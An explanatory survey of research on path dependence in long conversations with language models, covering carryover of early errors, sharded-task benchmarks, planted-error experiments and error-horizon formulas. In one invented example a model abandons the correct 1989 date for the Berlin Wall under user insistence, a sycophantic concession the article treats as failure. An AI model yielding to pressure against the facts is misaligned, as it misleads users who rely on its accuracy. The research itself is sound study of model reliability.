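# Path dependence in long conversations with language models: how early errors and concessions affect later turns

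## How a model's earlier replies become part of its later input

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models (neural networks that continue text) that their developers have trained further on dialogue so that they answer users' messages. What a chat model writes early in a long conversation can change what it writes much later. Two people may bring the same problem and the same facts and still leave with different answers because one of them got a wrong figure in the first reply. Path dependence is this effect of earlier turns on later replies when the task and the available information are the same.

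Path dependence can occur because the model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model sends it the whole transcript again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, tells them to send the full history with every request, and OpenAI likewise tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next input. Both companies now also offer to store the transcript on their own servers. That saves developers some work, but the model still receives the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all of it as input again at every step.

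The model receives the transcript as one long string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source library, describes how the software puts a marker before each message to show whose it is, joins the messages, and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's next message. The model then continues the string. Without the final marker, it may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

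A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply. Assistant history is the part of the context that the model wrote in earlier turns, though the model may not have written everything labelled as the assistant's. OpenAI describes messages with the assistant role as presumed to come from the model, and Anthropic lets developers insert assistant messages that Claude never wrote. A researcher can therefore insert "Yes" where the model would have written "No" and see how this affects later replies. Many experiments on path dependence work this way.

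### A reply as a draw

Write $u_1, u_2, \dots$ for the user's messages and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the model's replies. Reply $t$ is then a draw from a probability distribution:

$$r_t \sim p(r \mid u_1,\dots,u_t,\; r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

It is a draw because the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the chosen token joins the context for the next step. With $h_t$ for everything to the right of the bar and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

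$$p(r_t \mid h_t) = \prod_k p(w_k \mid h_t, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Once the reply is complete, it becomes part of the input that the model conditions on in every later turn. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, model AI conversations the same way and conclude that one model with one set of instructions yields a distribution of possible conversations.

Two conversations can start identically and diverge by chance. Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a classroom version of Twenty Questions to demonstrate this. The instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object, but no object has been chosen. In the example game, a player had established that the object was man-made and then asked whether it was relatively small. Tufino put that question to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 16 times with the same history and got 14 answers of "Yes" and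 two of "No". A game that continued from a "Yes" ended at a lamp, and one that continued from a "No" ended at a car.

Runs of the same model on the same task can diverge even without deliberate randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that use tools over many steps) at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. Small numerical differences in the computation still made the runs diverge. In one pair, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then proposed to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. That pair was hand-picked, but the overall figures also show that results vary between runs. One of the agents,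 run with ordinary randomness, solved about 34% of tasks per attempt, but it solved 53% in at least one of five attempts and only 16% in all five.

Early differences do not necessarily affect later replies. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) starts from the expectation that swapping one probable token for another would usually change only the surface of the text, and looks for "forking tokens", where the swap changes the outcome. The formula allows $r_t$ to depend on $r_1$, but the strength of that dependence has to be measured. Two replies sampled from the same history can differ, so a single pair of diverging conversations is weak evidence that $r_1$ caused the divergence. Measuring its effect requires comparing the distribution of many replies after one version of $r_1$ with the distribution of many replies after another.

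Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether a model's earlier answer affects a later one by comparing two conversations that differ in one token. The model gets a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, with its answer fixed to "Yes" or "No", and then a different question about chess. Armstrong measured the difference in the second answer's log-odds between the two versions, using the model's probabilities rather than sampled answers so that sampling randomness could not affect the result. Across 22 models, the first answer shifted the odds of the second, although nothing in the conversation asked the model to agree with itself. Such a shift does not necessarily change which answer the model gives.

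### Commitments that later turns build on

An early commitment is an answer, assumption or agreement from early in a conversation that later turns can build on. It may be correct, but problems start when it isn't. Three invented conversations show the main ways incorrect commitments arise.

A user asks how many days there are from 20 March to 5 May, and the model replies 45, when the correct answer is 46. The user then asks what parking will cost at £10 a day, and the model says £450. When asked for the stay in weeks, it says six weeks and three days. Both results are wrong because the model correctly multiplied and divided the wrong number of days.

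An unfounded assumption is harder to spot because it may not make any single sentence false. Suppose a user in Chicago asks for a packing list for a week in Georgia. The model assumes the user means the American state and says they can leave their passport and plug adaptor at home. Two turns later, the user mentions landing in Tbilisi. The model adds the passport to the list but still leaves the adaptor off.

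In the last case, a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the model correctly says 1989. The user insists that it was 1991, and the model apologises and accepts that date. When the user later asks for a timeline, the model places German reunification, which took place in 1990, a year before the fall of the Wall. Accepting 1991 was a concession, an early commitment made by giving way to the user without new evidence or argument. Concessions are one form of sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

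All three conversations are path-dependent, but they differ in what gets passed on. In the parking bill conversation, it is a number. In others it is a behaviour, and this is called carryover, where a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for carryover. If history had no influence, a false statement, for example, would be equally likely in the next turn whether or not the current turn contained one. Self-conditioning is the carryover of errors, where a model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. Drift is a gradual change in a model's stated views, persona or standards over a conversation.

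Lock-in is carryover so strong that the model does not recover even after later corrections or evidence. The plug adaptor is a small example, since the model fixed only half the list after the evidence arrived. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found similar carryover in real chats. In one, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model switched methods but kept a distance setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of the context.

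### Four things that look like path dependence

When a conversation goes wrong at turn 2 and is still wrong at turn 10, the cause may be path dependence or something else. Much of the disagreement over the size of the effect arises because experiments rule out different alternative explanations.

A model may do worse at turn 10 than at turn 2 because the context is longer, whatever it contains. To rule this out, a test has to hold the amount of text fixed and vary only its content. Neutralization, which replaces an earlier model reply with an empty phrase such as "Acknowledged" to see what changes later, also shortens the context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, therefore ran a second version in which they repeated the phrase until it was as long as the original reply.

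Hard questions that sit next to each other are a subtler problem, and economists faced a similar one long before chat models existed. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Unemployment itself may raise the risk, which Heckman called true state dependence. Or some people may always have been at higher risk, and the past spell only reflects that, which is spurious state dependence. Heckman illustrated the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red stands for being unemployed. If each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, past draws change the chance of drawing red again. If people instead hold urns with different fixed mixes, past draws still predict future ones but don't affect them.

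Differences in topic difficulty can look like self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Suppose half of all conversations are about an obscure topic on which a model gets 40% of answers wrong, and half are about an easy one on which it gets 10% wrong. Even if earlier answers have no influence on later ones, across all the conversations an error follows an error 34% of the time but follows a correct answer only 22% of the time.

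Simhi and colleagues measure carryover by adding the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that its absence continues. If history has no influence, the sum is 1. The invented example above gives 0.34 + 0.78 = 1.12, and they report 1.12 and 1.13 for false answers on two sets of factual questions. They had placed similar questions one after another, which tends to put questions of similar difficulty side by side. When they shuffled the questions, the measured carryover weakened. They take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent topic, but clustering by difficulty would produce the same result. Their figures for errors may still reflect real carryover, but the sum alone can't establish this. A better test would keep the sequence of questions fixed and change only the model's earlier reply, or at least compare the error rate on each question with the rate when that same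 question is asked alone.

Continuing pressure from the user can also be mistaken for a lasting effect of the first concession. A user who insists on 1991 in turn 2 may well insist again in turn 5, and the model may be giving in to the new pressure each time. Fresh and Shin describe the general problem: a user's temperament affects their messages, which affect the replies, so conversations in which the model conceded also differ from the others in who the users were. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep every user message identical, including the original pushback, and compare a version in which the model gave way with one in which it held firm. Ideally, the later messages are neutral questions.

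Replaying fixed messages leaves out how users react to the model's replies, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about their own replays. A real user who was told "no, it was 1989" might have dropped the matter. Tests with a simulated user who reacts to the model are more realistic, but then both sides of the conversation change at once. Replays measure the path dependence that comes from the model reading the transcript, and I expect the part that comes from users' reactions to be considerable too.

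The remaining case is justified updating, where new information makes a changed answer the right one. *FIGS*, a benchmark for sycophancy (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes this from sycophancy using the example of a team lead whose colleague missed a deadline. The model has said that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead replies only that the model should take their side, the model should keep its view. If they produce a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotaging the deadline, the model should change its view, and the benchmark also counts refusing to do so as a failure.

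A test must therefore give both versions of the conversation the same facts and arguments. This requires care in a sharded conversation, where the researcher splits a complete task into pieces and reveals one per turn, because each turn adds new information and the task requires some revision. Neutralization also requires care, because it may delete a correct intermediate result that later turns could have used.

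### Why consistency is usually wanted

Users usually want a model to stick to what it said. If a user and a model have agreed on a character's name, a date format or a plan for a piece of software, a model that reconsidered the choice at every turn would be of little use. Some requests make no sense without the earlier replies. In one chat that Huang and colleagues examined, a user asked for references and then replied that the second one wasn't working.

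Huang and colleagues found that response quality dropped substantially when they deleted the entire history, even though about 36% of later user messages were self-contained. Li and colleagues found that emptying the earlier replies caused 195 of 1,329 originally successful conversations, about 15%, to fail. So a reset, which restarts from a fresh or cleaned context that keeps only selected information, can remove good commitments along with bad ones.

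In Tufino's guessing game, the "No" about size was a rare accident, and every later answer conformed to it. This was correct play, because there was no true object for the answer to contradict and the player needed the answers to be consistent. Conforming in the same way to a wrong date for the Berlin Wall is a failure. The model's mistake is keeping a commitment it should have revised, either because the commitment never had a good basis or because later information overturned it.

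Revision can also be less complete than it looks. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined conversations in which a new value replaces an old one partway through. It hid the original mention of each value to measure how much that mention affected the model's preference between the two. Right after the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models no longer showed a detectable advantage for the new mention, and the other four depended more on the old one. The study measured shifts in probability rather than counting wrong answers. A test that checks for recovery only at the moment of correction would miss these shifts.

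## Early answers when a task is revealed piece by piece

People often explain what they want over several messages, so a model that answers the first one has to guess the rest. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a task arrives this way. The study appeared at ICLR 2026, and several later studies reuse its tasks.

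### The sharded-conversation test

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into shards, short pieces that each carry one item of information. The first shard gives the goal and the others supply details. The instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions (Code), writing database queries (Database), issuing commands to software tools (Actions), solving school maths problems (Math), captioning tables (Data-to-text) and summarising about twenty documents (Summary).

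The study ran each instruction in three ways. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, it gets at most one shard, or piece of the instruction, per turn. For most tasks a second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, choosing the next shard and rephrasing it casually. The model under test isn't told that more information is coming. In CONCAT, the model gets all the shards at once as a bulleted list, which tests whether splitting the instruction removed anything it needs. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the shards still contain the necessary information, and the problem is how they arrive.

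For the four tasks that have right and wrong answers, the software grades every complete solution the model offers. The conversation ends at the first correct solution or when the shards run out, so a model in SHARDED can try several times, which works in its favour.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran every combination of model, instruction and condition ten times. Each run gets a score $S_i$ from 0 to 100, and the $N = 10$ scores for one instruction give three measures:

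$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$\bar{P}$ is average performance. Aptitude, $A$, is how well the model does in its good runs. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap in performance between its good runs and its bad ones.

Average performance was 39% lower in SHARDED than in FULL, while CONCAT kept 95.1% of the FULL score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 98 on Actions in both single-message conditions and 36 in SHARDED. The CONCAT figure is high partly because Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions on which CONCAT scored below 80% of FULL in trial runs. But this selection also makes it hard to attribute the SHARDED losses to missing information.

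Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, with about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose reliability and keep most of their ability. That conclusion depends a good deal on how they define the two measures. On a task that scores either 0 or 100, an instruction that the model solves in two to eight of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to five therefore loses no aptitude by this measure. The figures do establish that a model can usually still solve the task in some sharded conversations but fails in others that give it the same facts.

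Random sampling could produce that pattern even if earlier turns had no effect. Laban and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 40 instructions. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED, unreliability stayed around 30 for both models, even with the simulated user at temperature 0. They attribute the remaining unreliability to small numerical differences of the kind that made Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents diverge. At normal settings, some of the unreliability also comes from the simulated user. With GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1, setting only the simulated user to 0 cut unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5.

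Two smaller experiments help separate the effect of early answers from that of conversation length. In one, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight shards. Both models became much less reliable with only two shards, and further splitting made little difference. In the other, the models translated a ten-sentence German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and they did as well as when they saw it whole. New sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones, so the models seldom had to revise earlier work.

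### The snowball problem

One of the Math instructions shows where having to take something back causes trouble. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In shards, it becomes:

| Turn | What the user reveals | Answer the facts so far support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | None |
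| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours |

"Three hours" at turn 4 isn't a mistake, because it follows from everything the user has said. At turn 5 the model can either work the problem out again or repair its old answer. Suppose it repairs. In three hours 24 snowballs melt, replacing them takes 1.2 hours, and the new answer is 4.2 hours. This looks careful and is wrong, because snowballs go on melting during the extra 1.2 hours. Repairing the repair adds another 0.48 hours, and so on, each step 0.4 times the one before:

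$$3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + \dots = \frac{3}{1 - 0.4} = 5$$

So patching leads to the right answer only if the model keeps making corrections forever. The model could instead start again from the net rate of 12 an hour and calculate the answer in one line.

Answering at turn 1 is riskier because the model has to make up numbers, such as 30 snowballs at 10 an hour, and these stay in the context next to the real ones. The order of the shards also matters. If the user mentions the melting before the target of 60, three hours isn't the right answer at any turn, so the model has no such answer to revise later.

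Laban and colleagues reproduce a real conversation that went wrong from the first turn. The user wanted a total calorie count for some pastries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, began by describing four irrelevant pastries. At turn 4 it correctly added the user's new information but also updated the pastries it had assumed. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, about half of the calculation.

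### Does answering early cause the failure?

Laban and colleagues sorted the Code and Math conversations by when the model first offered a complete solution. The average score was 30.9 when it did so in the first fifth of the conversation, and 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4 in the successive later fifths. The researchers suggest that premature solutions contain wrong assumptions, which conflict with what the user says later.

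The gap is large, but the model chose when to answer, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, the problems that models answer early may be harder. The stopping rule could also contribute to the gap, because a correct first attempt ends the conversation. If Laban and colleagues measured progress in turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt counts as coming in the last fifth, and the earlier fifths contain only conversations whose first attempt failed.

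Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, avoid the second problem by running every conversation to the end, whatever the model answers, and scoring only the final reply. They asked models about pictures and revealed the question, the picture or both in pieces. Across eleven openly available models, accuracy was .388, .458, .460, .473 and .403 when the model first committed to an answer in the first, second, third, fourth and last fifth of the conversation, respectively. The first fifth is still the worst, but it is less than nine points below the best, and the last is nearly as bad. Teja and colleagues point out that this too is only a correlation, and that forcing models to commit at a fixed turn would settle whether answering early lowers accuracy.

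The length of the answers hints more directly that models build on their old attempts. In Laban and colleagues' data, the last solutions in sharded conversations were typically 20–300% longer than solutions to the same tasks given in a single message. Even correct programs were longer, averaging 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL. Laban and colleagues call these answers bloated and attribute the extra length to the model adding to its earlier attempt without removing what no longer applies.

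They also compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. On Code, the 20% of runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3, and the 20% with the longest averaged 42.5. Five of the six tasks showed the same pattern. However, the longer replies could be a result of conversations already going badly rather than the cause.

Answers don't always bloat over a conversation. When Teja and colleagues split only the question, the first answer averaged 86 characters, against 18 for the same questions in a single message, but later answers got shorter, down to 57 characters by the tenth. Accuracy rose from .34 on the first attempt to .51 on the sixth, then fell to .26 on the tenth. The rise is probably just the result of the model receiving more of the question, since the questions come in three to six pieces and the model usually has all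 of them by the sixth attempt. Teja and colleagues take the fall to mean that a model still revising after six attempts is moving away from the answer. However, few conversations reach a tenth attempt, and the questions in those that do may well have been hard from the start.

The loss on at least one task in SHARDED, Summary, probably has little to do with early answers. The user adds documents at every turn of this task, and the models' summaries at turn 8 drew 20% of their citations from that turn's documents and only 8% from those of turn 2 or turn 3. Models are known to neglect material in the middle of a long context, whether the user or the model wrote it.

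### What changed by 2026

The 2025 scores are for models of that time, such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues tested a set that includes newer models, using nearly the same instructions at temperature 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between FULL and SHARDED scores was .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but not the smallest gap.

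These gaps are differences in score, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%, which is a share of the FULL score. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. In the 2025 study, its scores average .73 in FULL and .45 in SHARDED, a gap of .28. Li and colleagues found a gap of .193 for the same model, so the difference in set-up alone accounts for a good part of the apparent progress. Within Li and colleagues' results, the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna is about 30% smaller than for GPT-4o.

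Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found much larger losses. They used 414 of the same instructions, from the four tasks with right and wrong answers, and graded only the model's final reply. Splitting the task across turns lowered the average of eight models from 91.7% to 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 30 points, about twice its loss in Li and colleagues' test. Part of the difference is that Chen and colleagues leave out Data-to-text and Summary, and Summary was the most stable of Li and colleagues' six tasks. The averages also hide how uneven the losses are. The table gives the percentage correct in a single message and then across turns, for five of the eight models:

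| Model | Code | Math | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 76 → 34 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |

Splitting a coding task now barely lowers the scores of three of the newer models, whereas GPT-4o fell from 88 to 61 on Code in the 2025 study. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants and agents may be the reason. Results on Database and Actions look no better than before. The Actions results are also odd, because Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest model in the table, ranks first once the task is split.

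Teja and colleagues found small losses for two of these models on questions about pictures. Splitting the question lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from .693 to .654 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from .862 to .835. They told the models that the question might arrive over several turns, which may have reduced the losses. Laban and colleagues deliberately left out this instruction.

### When the user has a change of mind

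In the snowball problem, the user adds facts but never takes one back. Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in users who do. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. In two versions, the user gives the number of bags and then suggests changing it to 2. The user accepts the change in one version, so the answer becomes $150, and drops it in the other, so the answer is still $300. In a third version, the user suggests no change and only asks two questions about why the number of bags matters.

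Compared with the plain split task, accuracy fell by a further 5.55 points when the user accepted the change and 8.06 points when the user rejected it. Adding only the two harmless questions lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so more than half of each loss may come from the extra conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4 Flash stayed at 85% or above on Code in every version. The change in Code was always to the function's name, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 44% when the user accepted a new name.

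These losses are unlikely to come mainly from the model sticking to its earlier replies. Chen and colleagues ran a control that put the task, the suggestion and the decision into a single user message, so there were no earlier replies to stick to. Accuracy still fell by 5.74 points for accepted changes and 7.52 for rejected ones, nearly the same as over several turns. Mentioning a second value seems to be enough to cause errors, whether or not the model has already worked with the first.

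The wrong answers fit this explanation. When a model solved a task in the plain split version but failed it after a rejected change, Chen and colleagues found the rejected value somewhere in the final reply about 60% of the time. After an accepted change, the old value appeared in 31% of new failures. A value can appear in a reply without affecting the result, but in some cases it clearly did affect it. One task asked how much more Jairus earns than Jenny over 20 tasks at $0.80 and $0.50 each. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew it, and GPT-5.6 Luna answered $8 instead of $6.

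Repeated changes lower accuracy more. Across four models, four rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by 20.77 points, compared with 8.13 points for four clarifying exchanges. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports a similar decline on maths problems, where the accuracy of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 fell with each additional reveal, revision or switch of task.

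### Is the real problem a misunderstanding?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reject the view that models become unreliable over several turns. They argue that the model solves the wrong problem because it has misread what the user wants. With $R$ for the reply, $C$ for the context and $I$ for the user's intent, they split performance into two parts:

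$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

$P(R \mid I)$ is how well the model carries out a clear request, and $P(I \mid C)$ is how well it works out the request from the conversation. The argument is that the first stays the same over several turns while the second drops sharply. Users write short, vague messages, so the context doesn't contain enough information to determine what they want, and the model assumes they mean what an average user would. A larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants. On this view, an early tentative answer is sensible behaviour, because developers train models to be helpful and users dislike endless questions.

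Liu and colleagues' own tests confirm the drop. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, even though they had put the shards into a logical order to rule out a jumbled sequence as the cause. In the 2025 results, models kept about 60% of their performance, with the share ranging from 50.5% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues misread this as a constant loss of about 60% regardless of model size, and take it as a sign that scale can't help.

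By the last turn of these tests, the user has revealed every shard, and CONCAT shows that models can nearly always work from the shards alone, so the claim that the information is missing doesn't hold here. In Liu and colleagues' own remedy, a second model rewrites the conversation as one complete request. This raised scores by 20 to 24 points without asking the user anything, so the intent must have been recoverable from the transcript. Newer models have also nearly closed the gap on Code, which contradicts the idea that no amount of training could close it.

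A weaker version of the argument is more convincing and may explain the odd Actions scores. One Actions task asks for the total area of three triangular gardens, and the correct answer consists of three function calls. Suppose the user describes one garden per turn and the model makes one call each time. The user has everything they asked for, but the last reply contains only one call, so it would count as wrong under Chen and colleagues' grading. The conversation doesn't show whether the user wants just the new call or the whole list again. If this happens often, it would explain why stronger models do no better and why the rewriting helped most on Actions, by 40 to 46 points, compared with 8 to 30 on the other tasks.

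Even so, vague messages can't be the whole explanation. In Li and colleagues' replays, emptying the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes without any change to the user's messages. The two accounts are also less opposed than Liu and colleagues suggest. Unreliability measures how much results vary, and a misunderstanding that arises in only some runs can cause that variation.

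### Simulated users

Nearly all of these results come from conversations with a simulated user that reveals one fact at a time, eventually reveals them all, and doesn't object when the model assumes something false. Laban and colleagues accept that such conversations aren't natural. They checked 200 by hand and found errors that affected the outcome in about 2%. Chen and colleagues checked 2,345 simulated messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey a fact did so properly. These checks show that the simulator follows its instructions, but they don't show that real users behave the same way.

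The simulated user's wording also varies from run to run. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which adds document search to the sharded test, the simulated user phrased one clue 11 different ways over 15 conversations. Some of the difference between runs therefore comes from what the user said.

Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because real users also misunderstand, get frustrated and forget to mention things. Some evidence supports this. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played the user in the same set of agent tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated users with 1,000 real dialogues and finds that they miss some of the ways people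 behave in particular fields. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for human testers.

But real users can correct a false assumption, which the simulated user in the sharded test can't do. A person who reads "assuming Jay wants 30 snowballs" can reply that he wants 60 before later answers build on the mistake. Whether the sharded test overstates or understates the problem depends on how often people do this, which none of these studies measures.

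*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' follow-up questions, and GPT-5's score falls from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The drop may have occurred because the later questions were harder, since no version of the test presents them on their own.

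## What happens when the model's earlier replies are altered

Models that answer early tend to do worse, but this is only a correlation. Experiments that keep the user's messages fixed and change the model's earlier replies can test for a causal effect. Some add errors to the history, and others remove what the model wrote.

Armstrong changed only the model's first answer, from "Yes" to "No". In 21 of the 22 models, this moved the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In 15 of the models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for most pairs of questions. This can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the direction of the shift can also depend on things unrelated to the questions. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs in which a first "Yes" made a second "Yes"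 more likely rose from 12% to 81% when the developer's instructions described an assistant instead of a survey respondent.

Many of Armstrong's questions have no correct answer, so the test can't show whether errors lead to more errors. Testing for that requires a task in which every reply is right or wrong.

### Errors in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that is easy at every step. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model is given one word and replies with only the running total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

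Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the first test were almost always right on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in over half of its runs by turn 15. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers over long runs with almost no errors, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running total, and they became less accurate as the runs went on.

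A wrong total makes later totals wrong too, as in the parking bill example. Sinha and colleagues count only new mistakes, so they mark a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model wrote 60 when the correct total was 57, and the next word is worth 10, then 70 counts as correct.

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what fraction of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. The user's messages and the number of turns were the same for every fraction, so differences in length or difficulty can't explain the results.

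Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. This drop was smaller in larger models, and the largest, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. This effect is self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of errors that continuation includes more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each reply didn't show self-conditioning.

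The scoring rule would also penalise a model that corrected an old error by returning to the true total. This is unlikely to explain the decline, because the models had to answer without any working, and even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six of the numbers at once under that condition.

Self-conditioning is harder to establish in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated records of failed agent runs for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this describes 48% of failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general research questions. However, an agent may instead repeat a mistake because the same obstacle is still there.

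An early error can also persist when the model makes no new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger by adding 1 each time. With its history unaltered, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each of those later steps would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' rule. When each later message stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

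### How many steps before the first mistake?

Sinha and colleagues also derive a formula for how long a task a model can finish without a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $H$ steps in a row succeed with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ gives the horizon:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

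For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, this is $-0.693 / -0.01005$, or about 69. A model that gets 99% of steps right therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5% the horizon is about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles it.

The formula assumes that $p$ never changes. If the error rate is 1% for the first 25 steps and 2% after that, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at step 47, compared with step 69 with a constant 1% rate.

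Self-conditioning also violates the assumption, but it doesn't shorten this horizon, because the horizon ends at the first mistake and the model has no earlier errors to condition on before then. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% from then on. Its horizon is still 69 steps, but over 100 steps it makes about 4.3 errors on average instead of one. Someone who estimated $p$ from all 100 steps would get about 0.957 and wrongly predict a horizon of 16 steps.

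If the error rate rises among steps with no earlier error, the rise must have another cause, such as conversation length or harder steps. In Serval's ledger, the model also had to flag records it had seen before. On steps with no earlier error of any kind, it made 3 flagging errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. These are few errors, and the later steps were harder because the most widely separated duplicates appeared only late in the run.

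The formula also assumes that one error ruins the task, although models sometimes correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model with three states to allow for this. A run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$ or fails with probability $b$. Its chance of recovering before it fails is therefore:

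$$\frac{r}{r+b}$$

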